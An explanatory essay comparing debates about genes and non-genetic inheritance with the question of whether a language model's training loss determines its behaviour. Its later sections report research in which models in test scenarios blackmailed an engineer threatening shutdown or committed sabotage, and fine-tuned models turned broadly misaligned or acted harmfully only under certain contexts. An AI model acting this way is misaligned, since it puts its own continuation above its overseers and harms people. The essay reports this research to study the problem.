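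Four of the five radial plants later produced some flowers closer to the ordinary form. The geneticists grew cuttings from different branches of one unstable plant. The cuttings with nearly ordinary flowers had lost much of the methylation, and *Lcyc* was active in them again. This is good evidence that methylation silenced the gene, although the tests could not rule out the loss of a short piece of DNA nearby.

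The toadflax is therefore a case of non-genetic inheritance that affects an organism's form. But the crosses followed it for only two generations and do not show that the same mark has survived since Linnaeus. The frequent reversions also suggest the mark is much less stable than a typical mutation.

### Mothers who lick

Mother rats' licking affects their pups' responses to stress as well as their sons' mating behaviour. Some mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others, and their pups grow up to have milder hormonal responses to stress. In 2004 Ian Weaver, Michael Meaney and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal linked this difference to methylation. They studied a gene for a stress-hormone receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to end the stress response. At one site near the start of this gene, methylation was almost universal in the adult offspring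 of mothers that licked little and rare in the offspring of mothers that licked a lot. The difference appeared in the first week after birth.

To separate the effects of care from those of genes, the researchers cross-fostered newborn pups, giving them to mothers of the other type. The pups developed the methylation pattern typical of their adoptive mother's offspring. In a 1999 cross-fostering experiment, the same laboratory had found that daughters grew up to lick their own pups about as much as their adoptive mothers had licked them. Licking can therefore recur across generations without a genetic difference. But each mother's behaviour produces the methylation mark again in her pups' brains, and the mark does not pass through the egg or sperm.

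The evidence for methylation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of care. The groups of animals were small, and the brain samples contained several types of cell, so a difference in the mix of cells could look like a difference in methylation. In 2009 William Daniels and colleagues repeatedly separated rat pups from their mothers, which changed the pups' stress hormone levels but not the methylation of the same region of the gene. This casts doubt on the idea that methylation of the region generally reflects early care, though it was not a failed replication, because being separated is different from being licked less. The cross-fostering result would stand even if another mechanism were responsible.

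### How long do the marks last?

*Epigenetics again* (2011), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's website Why Evolution Is True, argued that methylation was unlikely to matter much in evolution, because every evolutionarily important change that biologists had traced to a position in the genome had turned out to be a mutation. The post also cited a new study that compared lines of thale cress, a small weed, after 30 generations apart. Changes in methylation had not built up steadily over time, which suggests that many sites gain and lose marks repeatedly.

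The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* quotes a standard that the evolutionary biologist George Williams set in 1966 for how stable a change must be for selection to act on it. Hereditary information counts as a gene, in his evolutionary sense, if selection for or against it is at least several times stronger than its rate of change. Later measurements in thale cress put the chance that a methylated site loses its mark at about six in 10,000 per generation. A mark that gave a plant a 1% advantage would therefore easily meet Williams's condition.

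At that rate, an average methylation mark would last about 1,600 generations, whereas an average DNA base in the same plant lasts more than 100 million. Methylation could therefore contribute to adaptation over hundreds of generations, but it is unlikely to preserve a trait for millions of years without constant selection. These rates come from sites across the genome, most of which have no known effect on the plant. Marks that do affect the plant may be less stable, as in toadflax.

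The claim that no adaptation rests on methylation now faces a serious counterexample. In 2025 Xianwei Song, Xiaofeng Cao and colleagues reported that exposing cold-sensitive rice to cold over several generations had produced a cold-tolerant line. The line had lost methylation near the start of a gene called *ACT1*, and it kept both this change and its tolerance for at least five generations without cold. Editing the methylation directly confirmed that its loss was largely responsible for the tolerance. Among cultivated varieties, low methylation at this site is also correlated with cold tolerance and with where the rice grows. Selection by farmers or the climate would explain this pattern, although a geographical correlation can have other causes.

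Mammals are a harder case because they erase most of their methylation twice in each generation, once in the early embryo and once in the cells that produce eggs or sperm. In 2023 Yuta Takahashi, Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte and colleagues added methylation to the control regions of two metabolic genes in mouse stem cells and bred mice from them. The methylation and the resulting metabolic problems persisted for several generations. But the marks disappeared from the cells that produce eggs and sperm, then came back in the next generation's embryos. Something else must have carried the difference between generations, but the experiment did not identify it.

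Evidence also suggests that selection could combine several marks. In 2014 Sandra Cortijo and colleagues studied lines of thale cress that had almost identical DNA but differed in methylation at hundreds of places. A few of these regions accounted for 60 to 90% of the heritable variation in flowering time and root length, and the researchers could select for them. The differences originally came from a mutation that disrupts methylation, so although the experiment shows what selection can do with such variation, it doesn't show how often the variation arises in nature.

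### The extended replicator

Philosophers argued about how to accommodate such cases before most of this evidence was available. Dawkins called anything that gets copied a "replicator", with genes as his main example. In "The Extended Replicator" (1996), Sterelny, Smith and Dickison kept his framework but counted some non-genetic things as replicators too. They hoped to recognise other forms of inheritance without accepting the developmental systems view that the whole life cycle is what evolves.

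They needed a definition of copying that was neither too strict nor too loose. It isn't enough for a cause to resemble its effect, since, as Zachar and Szathmáry quote them, "A fossil of a leaf is not a copy of a leaf". They also required an evolved function in development, as they did for semantic content. Stegmann lists things that broad definitions of this kind include, among them learned birdsong, attachment to a type of nest site, bacteria that live inside their hosts, membranes and methylation patterns.

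Griffiths and Gray replied in 1997 that the definition of an extended replicator included everything they wanted it to. They count an interaction as part of a developmental system only if its role in producing a trait has an evolutionary explanation, and a resource with that sort of history will usually have an evolved function in development too. So the definition did not keep out the holism that worried Sterelny and his co-authors. But if birdsong, membranes and DNA are all replicators, knowing that something is a replicator no longer lets us infer whether it can pass on a change, or how many changes it can pass on.

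Zachar and Szathmáry compare birds and nests to molecules in a chemical cycle. A bird builds a nest, the nest helps it to raise young, and the young build more nests, so birds and nests multiply together. A nest cannot start the cycle by itself, but neither can DNA without enzymes. Zachar and Szathmáry therefore accept that nests are replicators, though only "dependent" ones, and hold that in the simple case the heritable information is in the bird. If someone weaves a red ribbon into a nest, the chicks raised in it will not weave red ribbons into theirs, whereas if a base changes in the bird's DNA, copies of that DNA will have the new base.

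Griffiths and Gray also resisted dividing inheritance into separate channels, because each inherited resource affects development only in combination with the others. James Griesemer and colleagues answered in 2005 that channels can be physically distinct even if their effects are not independent. In the toadflax, geneticists could distinguish the methylation of *Lcyc* from its sequence and show which made the difference. But this separation has limits, because the methylation could not have reached the next generation without the DNA that carried it.

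### Weber's test

In 2005, Weber proposed a stricter notion, which he called hereditary replication. As Stegmann reports it, a factor qualifies only if a change in it both passes to future generations and affects the trait that the factor helps to produce. The nest with the ribbon does not qualify, nor do the substances that set the layout of a fruit fly's body.

Weber also excludes cell organelles. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, are a special case because they have their own DNA, and mothers can pass mutations in it to their offspring. But the encyclopedia notes that defenders of a gene-centred view can count this as more genetic inheritance.

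Stegmann accepts that a few non-genetic factors pass the test. His examples are the toadflax, some traits in mice, and an inherited change in the eye colour of fruit flies. He adds that methylation is probably the only mechanism that can sustain this kind of inheritance, but his fly example counts against that. Fruit flies have almost no DNA methylation, and the change in eye colour came from how proteins package the DNA.

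| Case | How long researchers followed it | How the difference reaches the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Radial toadflax | 2 generations | With the methylated gene |
| Cold-tolerant rice | At least 5 generations | With the gene that has lost its methylation |
| Mice with edited methylation | Several generations | Unknown, since the marks disappear and return |
| Licking in rats | From foster mothers to daughters | Through the mother's behaviour |
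| Reversed rows in *Paramecium* | Hundreds of cell divisions | Through the existing rows |

The toadflax, the rice and the *Paramecium* all pass Weber's test. Licking passes if the factor is the mother's behaviour, but not if it is the methylation in her brain, which her pups do not inherit. In the mice, a change certainly persists and affects a trait, but nobody has identified the factor that survives throughout.

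These results refute the claim that only genes pass on heritable differences. They weaken the argument from cumulative selection much less, because Weber's test concerns a single change, whereas an eye or a wing requires a long series of changes, each preserved while selection adds the next. Apart from human culture, no known non-genetic system has accumulated changes in this way on anything like the scale of DNA. Jablonka and Lamb answer that non-genetic variants can still affect which genetic variants selection favours. Jablonka adds that inheritance need not be so faithful when organisms filter out harmful variants before passing them on, as animals do when they abandon behaviour that fails. Both points give non-genetic inheritance a role in evolution, but a different one from that of genes. Even if genes alone could build adaptations, Lehrman and Oyama's warning would still apply, because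 a special role in evolution does not imply a special role in development.

Much of this argument now takes place in the debate over the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a set of proposals for amending the gene-based theory of the mid-twentieth century. Jablonka and Lamb's *Inheritance Systems and the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (2020) argues that current knowledge of non-genetic inheritance requires biologists to revise and extend that theory. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had already responded to such claims in 1995, arguing that selection acting on undirected mutations remains the fundamental process. Other critics see the new name as branding for revisions that biologists were making anyway, and the encyclopedia points out that many of the mechanisms are already part of ordinary biology.

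## Is a training loss privileged in the way genes have been?

Critics of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often say that a model "only predicts the next token" because its makers trained it to do that. They attribute the result to one of several joint causes, the formula that scores the model's predictions during training, much as older accounts of development attributed the organism to its genes.

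### How a language model is made

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able" (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Given some text, a language model returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. To write a reply, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again (*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, 2026).

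The model is a neural network made of many simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The architecture is the network's design, including how many units it has and how they connect. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) reports that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. These start out random, so an untrained model's predictions are useless.

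Training adjusts the weights using data, at first a huge collection of text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a formula called the training loss scores the predictions. For a text of T tokens, the usual loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of ½, the loss for the token is 1 bit. If it gave ⅛, the loss is 3 bits, and if it was certain and right, the loss is zero. Programmers usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

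Training then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the rule, which for a weight w is

new w = w − γ × dL/dw

Here dL/dw is how steeply the loss rises as w increases, and γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If w is 0.50, the slope is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.48. This procedure is called gradient descent.

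Developers then train the same network further. In instruction tuning, they use examples of instructions followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or whether an answer is correct. A reward with its sign reversed is a quantity to minimize, so rewards raise the same questions as losses. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter.

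Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The model's behaviour then also depends on its context of use (the prompt, instructions, tools and setting). For example, software can run part of the output as a database search and add the results to the text the model reads next.

### "It only predicts the next token"

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models write by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, not by thinking. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in The Argument, that this describes only the first stage of training. Piper asked GPT-2, an early model that had been through only that stage, who was president in 1880. The model continued the question as if it came from a history book and made up the details, whereas a modern chatbot would answer. GPT-2 is also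 far smaller than modern chatbots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of later training. One reader objected that models at every stage are next-token predictors, and that almost all their information comes from the first stage.

The reader is right about what a model outputs, but this puts no limit on the texts it can write. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

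P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* points out that a good enough next-token predictor could match any distribution of texts, including texts that people wrote by thinking hard. The paper also considers the worry that real predictors are imperfect. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an argument, only 37% of 100-token arguments would survive. This is a reason to check a model's accuracy, but it does not show that a predictor cannot reason.

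The next-token argument can reach that conclusion only by inferring what goes on inside the network from what the loss scored. This inference resembles the phylogeny fallacy, which confuses why a trait evolved with how it develops. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly points out that although evolution favoured brains that helped people survive and reproduce, someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction.

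Alexander also describes research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points on a curve in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curve. Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, yet nobody could have worked out this mechanism from the loss. The finding shows why researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it makes a prediction, though it does not settle whether Claude understands anything.

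### What a loss has in common with a gene

A training loss is more like a criterion of selection than a gene, because it determines which changes to the weights count as improvements. Organisms pass copies of their genes to their offspring and use them throughout life, whereas a model does not copy its loss or use it when running. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), Erden and Faltings describe gradient descent as a "selective force" that strengthens some of the initial random weights and weakens others. They add that this process, unlike evolution, does not keep producing new variation.

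Writers who compare machine learning with biology disagree about what corresponds to what. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats the written specification of an algorithm as the counterpart of the genome, and training as part of development. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token training to how a brain learns from experience. The parity objection applies whenever someone credits a result to one of several joint causes and treats the rest as background, so it does not depend on any of these comparisons.

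Hardly anyone has applied developmental systems theory to machine learning. Erden and Faltings draw on a neighbouring field, evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in development produce new forms, and they aim to design better learning systems. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber come closest in a short paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They cite Oyama and describe DNA as one of many resources that an organism needs. They compare the next-token argument to the "gene's eye view", on which selection acts only on genes, but in their analogy genes correspond to tokens, which the model assembles into sentences.

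They ask readers to imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers began adapting it as a toy, and later training similarly adapts a language model for answering questions. This second argument still defines a model by what its makers optimised it for, and only adds later goals to token prediction. The baseball example is more useful because the difference between the two models comes from their training data.

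Grzankowski and colleagues do not ask whether a loss is an actual difference maker or a specific cause. Applying these tests to a loss is an extrapolation from the debate about genes, and developmental systems theorists have not endorsed it.

### The case for starting from the loss

There is a good case for giving the loss special attention, because text alone does not determine how a network's weights should change. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that an AI's training data and procedure matter more than its architecture and learning algorithm. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that an environment is not training data until someone specifies how to turn situations into losses or rewards. If the minus sign in the loss formula were removed, training the same network on the same text would produce a model that gave the right token as little probability as possible.

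Designers also choose the loss and can write it on one line. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that users define the reward to encourage the behaviour they want. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the training objective is a good place to start analysing a model, because people understand it much better than the network. Researchers can use the objective to predict how the model will behave and then test the prediction.

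The best-known example is McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They predicted that a model trained this way would be biased towards common sentences, even in tasks with only one right answer. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, on which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

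Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the right sentence fits the code ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, the model will favour the wrong sentence by ten to one. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence no chance of fitting the code, so its frequency would not matter, but real models are never that certain.

The experiments supported the prediction. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues report that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

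OpenAI then trained a model called o1 by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. They concluded that an explanation of this kind has to take account of every form of optimisation a model has been through. More capable models have since replaced both systems, so the figures are out of date, but they show that reasoning from the loss can predict surprising errors.

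However, the loss alone could not have yielded these predictions. "30" is a likely answer because of what people write. The 2023 paper also found that GPT-4 was much better at a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places than at one that shifts it by two. People use the first about 60 times more often online, and if they had preferred the second, the same loss would probably have produced the opposite result. McCoy and colleagues recognise this, defining the problem a model has to solve by its training task, training data and architecture together. They do not expect this approach to explain everything about a model.

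### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a bolder claim for the objective, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings because they helped it win, though nobody rewarded it for good openings specifically.

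The same method produced different abilities when AlphaZero played chess, so the difference comes from the rules of the game rather than the reward for winning. Silver and colleagues also say that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", because many rewards in a rich environment would call for similar abilities. If they are right, an agent needs some reward, but which one makes little difference to its general abilities. McGill University course slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan, which gives the environment some of the credit.

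TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues mostly show their hypothesis is consistent with known cases, which is weak evidence when almost any ability could serve some reward. Other critics have asked whether a single number can express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of a standard kind can express some tasks, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed as a reward. These results show limits on what designers can specify through a reward, but not how much of an agent's ability comes from the reward and how much from its environment.

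### Applying the biological tests

The simplest test is whether the loss determines any behaviour without the other ingredients. Suppose that "the sky is" continues with "blue" 90% of the time and "grey" 10% of the time in one collection of text, and the other way round in another. If two models with the same architecture and the same loss each learn one collection perfectly, the first will give "blue" a probability of 90% and the second will give it 10%.

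| Model trained on | Probability it gives "blue" | Loss on mostly blue text | Loss on mostly grey text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue text | 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Mostly grey text | 10% | 3.0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The models have the same loss formula and reach the same score on their own data, but they make opposite predictions. The formula requires each model to match its data, and the data determine what matching involves. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that chess games can also serve as data, with each move as a token and each game as a sentence. A model trained on them would predict moves.

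The skills needed to reduce the same loss can also vary greatly with the data. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes a model that learned to predict the next character in customer reviews. It learned to detect whether a review was happy or angry because that improved its predictions. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a hypothetical example in which doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease, recording what happens without understanding it. A model that has to predict the next symptom would do better if it worked out how the disease develops.

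The loss does set the direction of every update, as its defender could reply, but it does so jointly with the data and the network. Suppose a model partway through training gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If the text continues with "blue", the formula's correction is to raise the score for "blue" in proportion to 0.4 and lower the score for "grey" by the same amount. If the text continues with "grey", the correction is to raise "grey" in proportion to 0.6 and lower "blue" by the same amount. The formula turns the mismatch between prediction and text into a correction, the text determines which way the correction goes, and the architecture and current weights determine how it spreads through the network.

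The loss is also not an actual difference maker in any population of models that share it, such as the baseball and baking models. This depends on which population is chosen, as it does for genes. If a developer trained several models on the same text with different losses, the loss would be the actual difference maker among them.

Causal specificity seems to favour the data even more clearly, at least if we only count the values each cause can take. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of only ten tokens can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so picking one out takes 156 bits, while picking one of a thousand losses takes about 10. By this measure, the data look like the tuning dial on a radio and the loss like the on/off switch. But specificity also depends on whether different values have different effects. Changing one sentence among billions will usually make no noticeable difference to a model,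 so a vast number of datasets lead to almost the same behaviour.

The range of possible losses can also be large. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by choosing a reward specifically for it, and a reward that scored every possible answer separately would be a very fine dial. In practice, rewards based on human preferences often come from a second network trained on people's judgments, so the reward itself depends on a good deal of data. Comparing the loss to a switch therefore works best for the standard next-token formula.

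The word "loss" can also make the formula look more powerful than it is. Erden and Faltings define the quantity that training reduces as an average over all the examples in the dataset. Loss in this sense already includes the data, so it is almost trivial that it shapes the model. The next-token argument depends on a narrower sense, in which the loss is only the formula, and the sky example shows how little the formula determines.

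### "Nothing else" but the dataset

It would be just as mistaken to attribute a model's behaviour to its data alone. James Betker (2023) did this in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after training many image-generating models at OpenAI. Betker reported that models with quite different architectures produced the same images when trained on the same dataset, and concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

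The post gives no measurements, and its conclusion goes further than the observation. Betker says the models converge if they have enough weights and train for long enough, which makes size and training time channel conditions. The models compared did have different losses, since some built images piece by piece and others by removing noise, but both kinds of loss train a model to imitate its dataset. A loss that rewarded something else, such as images as unlike the dataset as possible, would produce very different behaviour from the same pictures.

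Other researchers name several causes from the start. In 2019 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues proposed studying brains in terms of the three things that designers specify in an artificial network: the objective, the learning rule that changes the weights, and the architecture. McCoy and colleagues include the data, which this list omits, but leave out the learning rule. Neither list includes the context of use, although a model with the same weights may answer a question under one set of instructions and refuse it under another.

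## What changes when the loss stays fixed and the data, architecture or context vary?

With the loss formula fixed, a laboratory can easily train the same network on several collections of text, train different networks on the same text, or add an instruction to every example. A geneticist who studies people cannot easily run comparable experiments.

### Changing the text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran comparisons of this kind with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to standard test questions. Both losses fall as a model improves, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these fell on the same curve.

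They compared Llama with Mamba to vary the architecture. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in which each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier one. Mamba instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size. The table gives results for models with about 420 million weights after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
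|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (books, papers, code and web pages) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same architecture, loss formula and average loss on general text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the loss on those answers by at most 0.16.

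Most of the 0.74 comes from one of the five tests, MMLU, a set of questions on school and professional subjects. The model trained on educational pages has a loss of 2.24 on MMLU, compared with 5.33 for the model trained on general web pages. The general web model does slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. The choice of text therefore affects which tasks a model does well on more than it affects overall performance.

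This experiment doesn't show that architecture is unimportant. It compares models that have reached similar losses, and some architectures need much more compute than others to get there. One group of models also departed from the expected curve, possibly because their first and last layers shared weights. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that every model used a standard loss function, which may partly explain why such different architectures ended up so alike.

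Text can also change how a model behaves in situations that the text never describes. Researchers at Anthropic test for this with fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent and has a chance to do something seriously wrong. In one, it learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 (trained the finished model further) on several sets of conversations, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

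| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model declines to do wrong in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model behaves well in every conversation in the second and third rows, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the text. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the extra instructions they used to elicit the reasoning may also have improved the answers in other ways. Quality clearly mattered in the last row, where the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to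 fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

Training on the advice conversations gave the most surprising result, because in them the user has the dilemma and the model only comments on it. They worked as well as a far larger set of near copies of the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In all these cases the model was learning to predict its training text, so nobody could have worked out from the loss formula that advice on a copyright dispute would make a model less likely to blackmail an engineer.

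Earlier text can also alter the effect of later text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a case in which the documents linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values, and later training in one trait brought out the other. Similarly, the response of Waddington's embryonic tissue to a stimulus depended on the state the tissue had already reached.

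### Changing the starting weights

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls. When the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "owl".

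Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also showed mathematically that if teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student therefore picks up other traits of the teacher along with the numbers.

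Some later experiments fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between two families of models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting the letters in words. The teacher was a Qwen model with extra training in this skill, and the students learned from its answers to ordinary requests. A Qwen student reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student that had learned from an ordinary teacher.

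But a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had published versions with different starting weights and different training text. They trained tens of thousands of students on number sequences under various settings, and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

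| Family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | They are the same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
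| OLMo | Starting weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | The text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row. Even between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of students beat every control, far more than chance would produce. So the original claim was too strong, but transfer is much more reliable and usually much larger when teacher and student are the same model. If transfer between different models is usually this small, that would help explain the negative results from other laboratories.

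Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Pythia students trained on these random lists still showed 40 to 92% of the original transfer, while OLMo students showed only 5 to 36%. At least in Pythia, much of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, which varies with its preference. The lists therefore carry information about the teacher in the sense that they correlate with its preference, but whether a student trained on them comes to favour owls depends on the student's own weights, which act as a channel condition.

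### Equal losses, different networks

Networks that reach the same loss can also differ considerably. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, when developers commonly judged models by their loss on new text. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196). Their models learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on either side. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could recover facts about a sentence's grammar from the network's internal activity.

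| Model | Loss | Accuracy on one grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% |
| Training designed to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% |
| A table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% |

The third model has a perfect loss but the lowest accuracy, so ranking the three models by loss alone would have wrongly put it first. It represents a sentence only by the correct probabilities for its missing words, which were less useful for this task than the ordinary network's internal activity.

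The second row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made that model worse by adding another objective to its training. The two networks therefore had different loss formulas, even though they reached almost the same loss on the hidden words. Two of the paper's other comparisons avoid this problem. Larger models were up to 6.9 points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

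Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's size made almost no difference once they accounted for its loss. The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues trained their models on artificial text until the loss could hardly fall any further, whereas models of real text remain far from that point. Liu and colleagues also examined their models' internal activity, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored their models' answers.

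### Changing the context

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples that answered requests for code with insecure code and no warning. The model then began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

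In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they surrounded the same questions with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the note. So in GPT-4.1, the classroom requests had confined the bad behaviour to contexts like those in training rather than removing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

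Another of their experiments separates the training data from the context of use. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poisonous ingredients. With the same weights, none of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Developers can influence what a model learns by changing the context of its training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. When they used an instruction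 about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower-case text.

Telling a model to speak Spanish during training can stop it from learning to speak Spanish without being told. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the instruction makes Spanish words more probable, and the training correction shrinks as the right token becomes more probable. If a Spanish word has a probability of 2% without the instruction and 90% with it, the correction is proportional to 0.98 in the first case but only 0.10 in the second. The smaller correction does little to change the weights in a way that would make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

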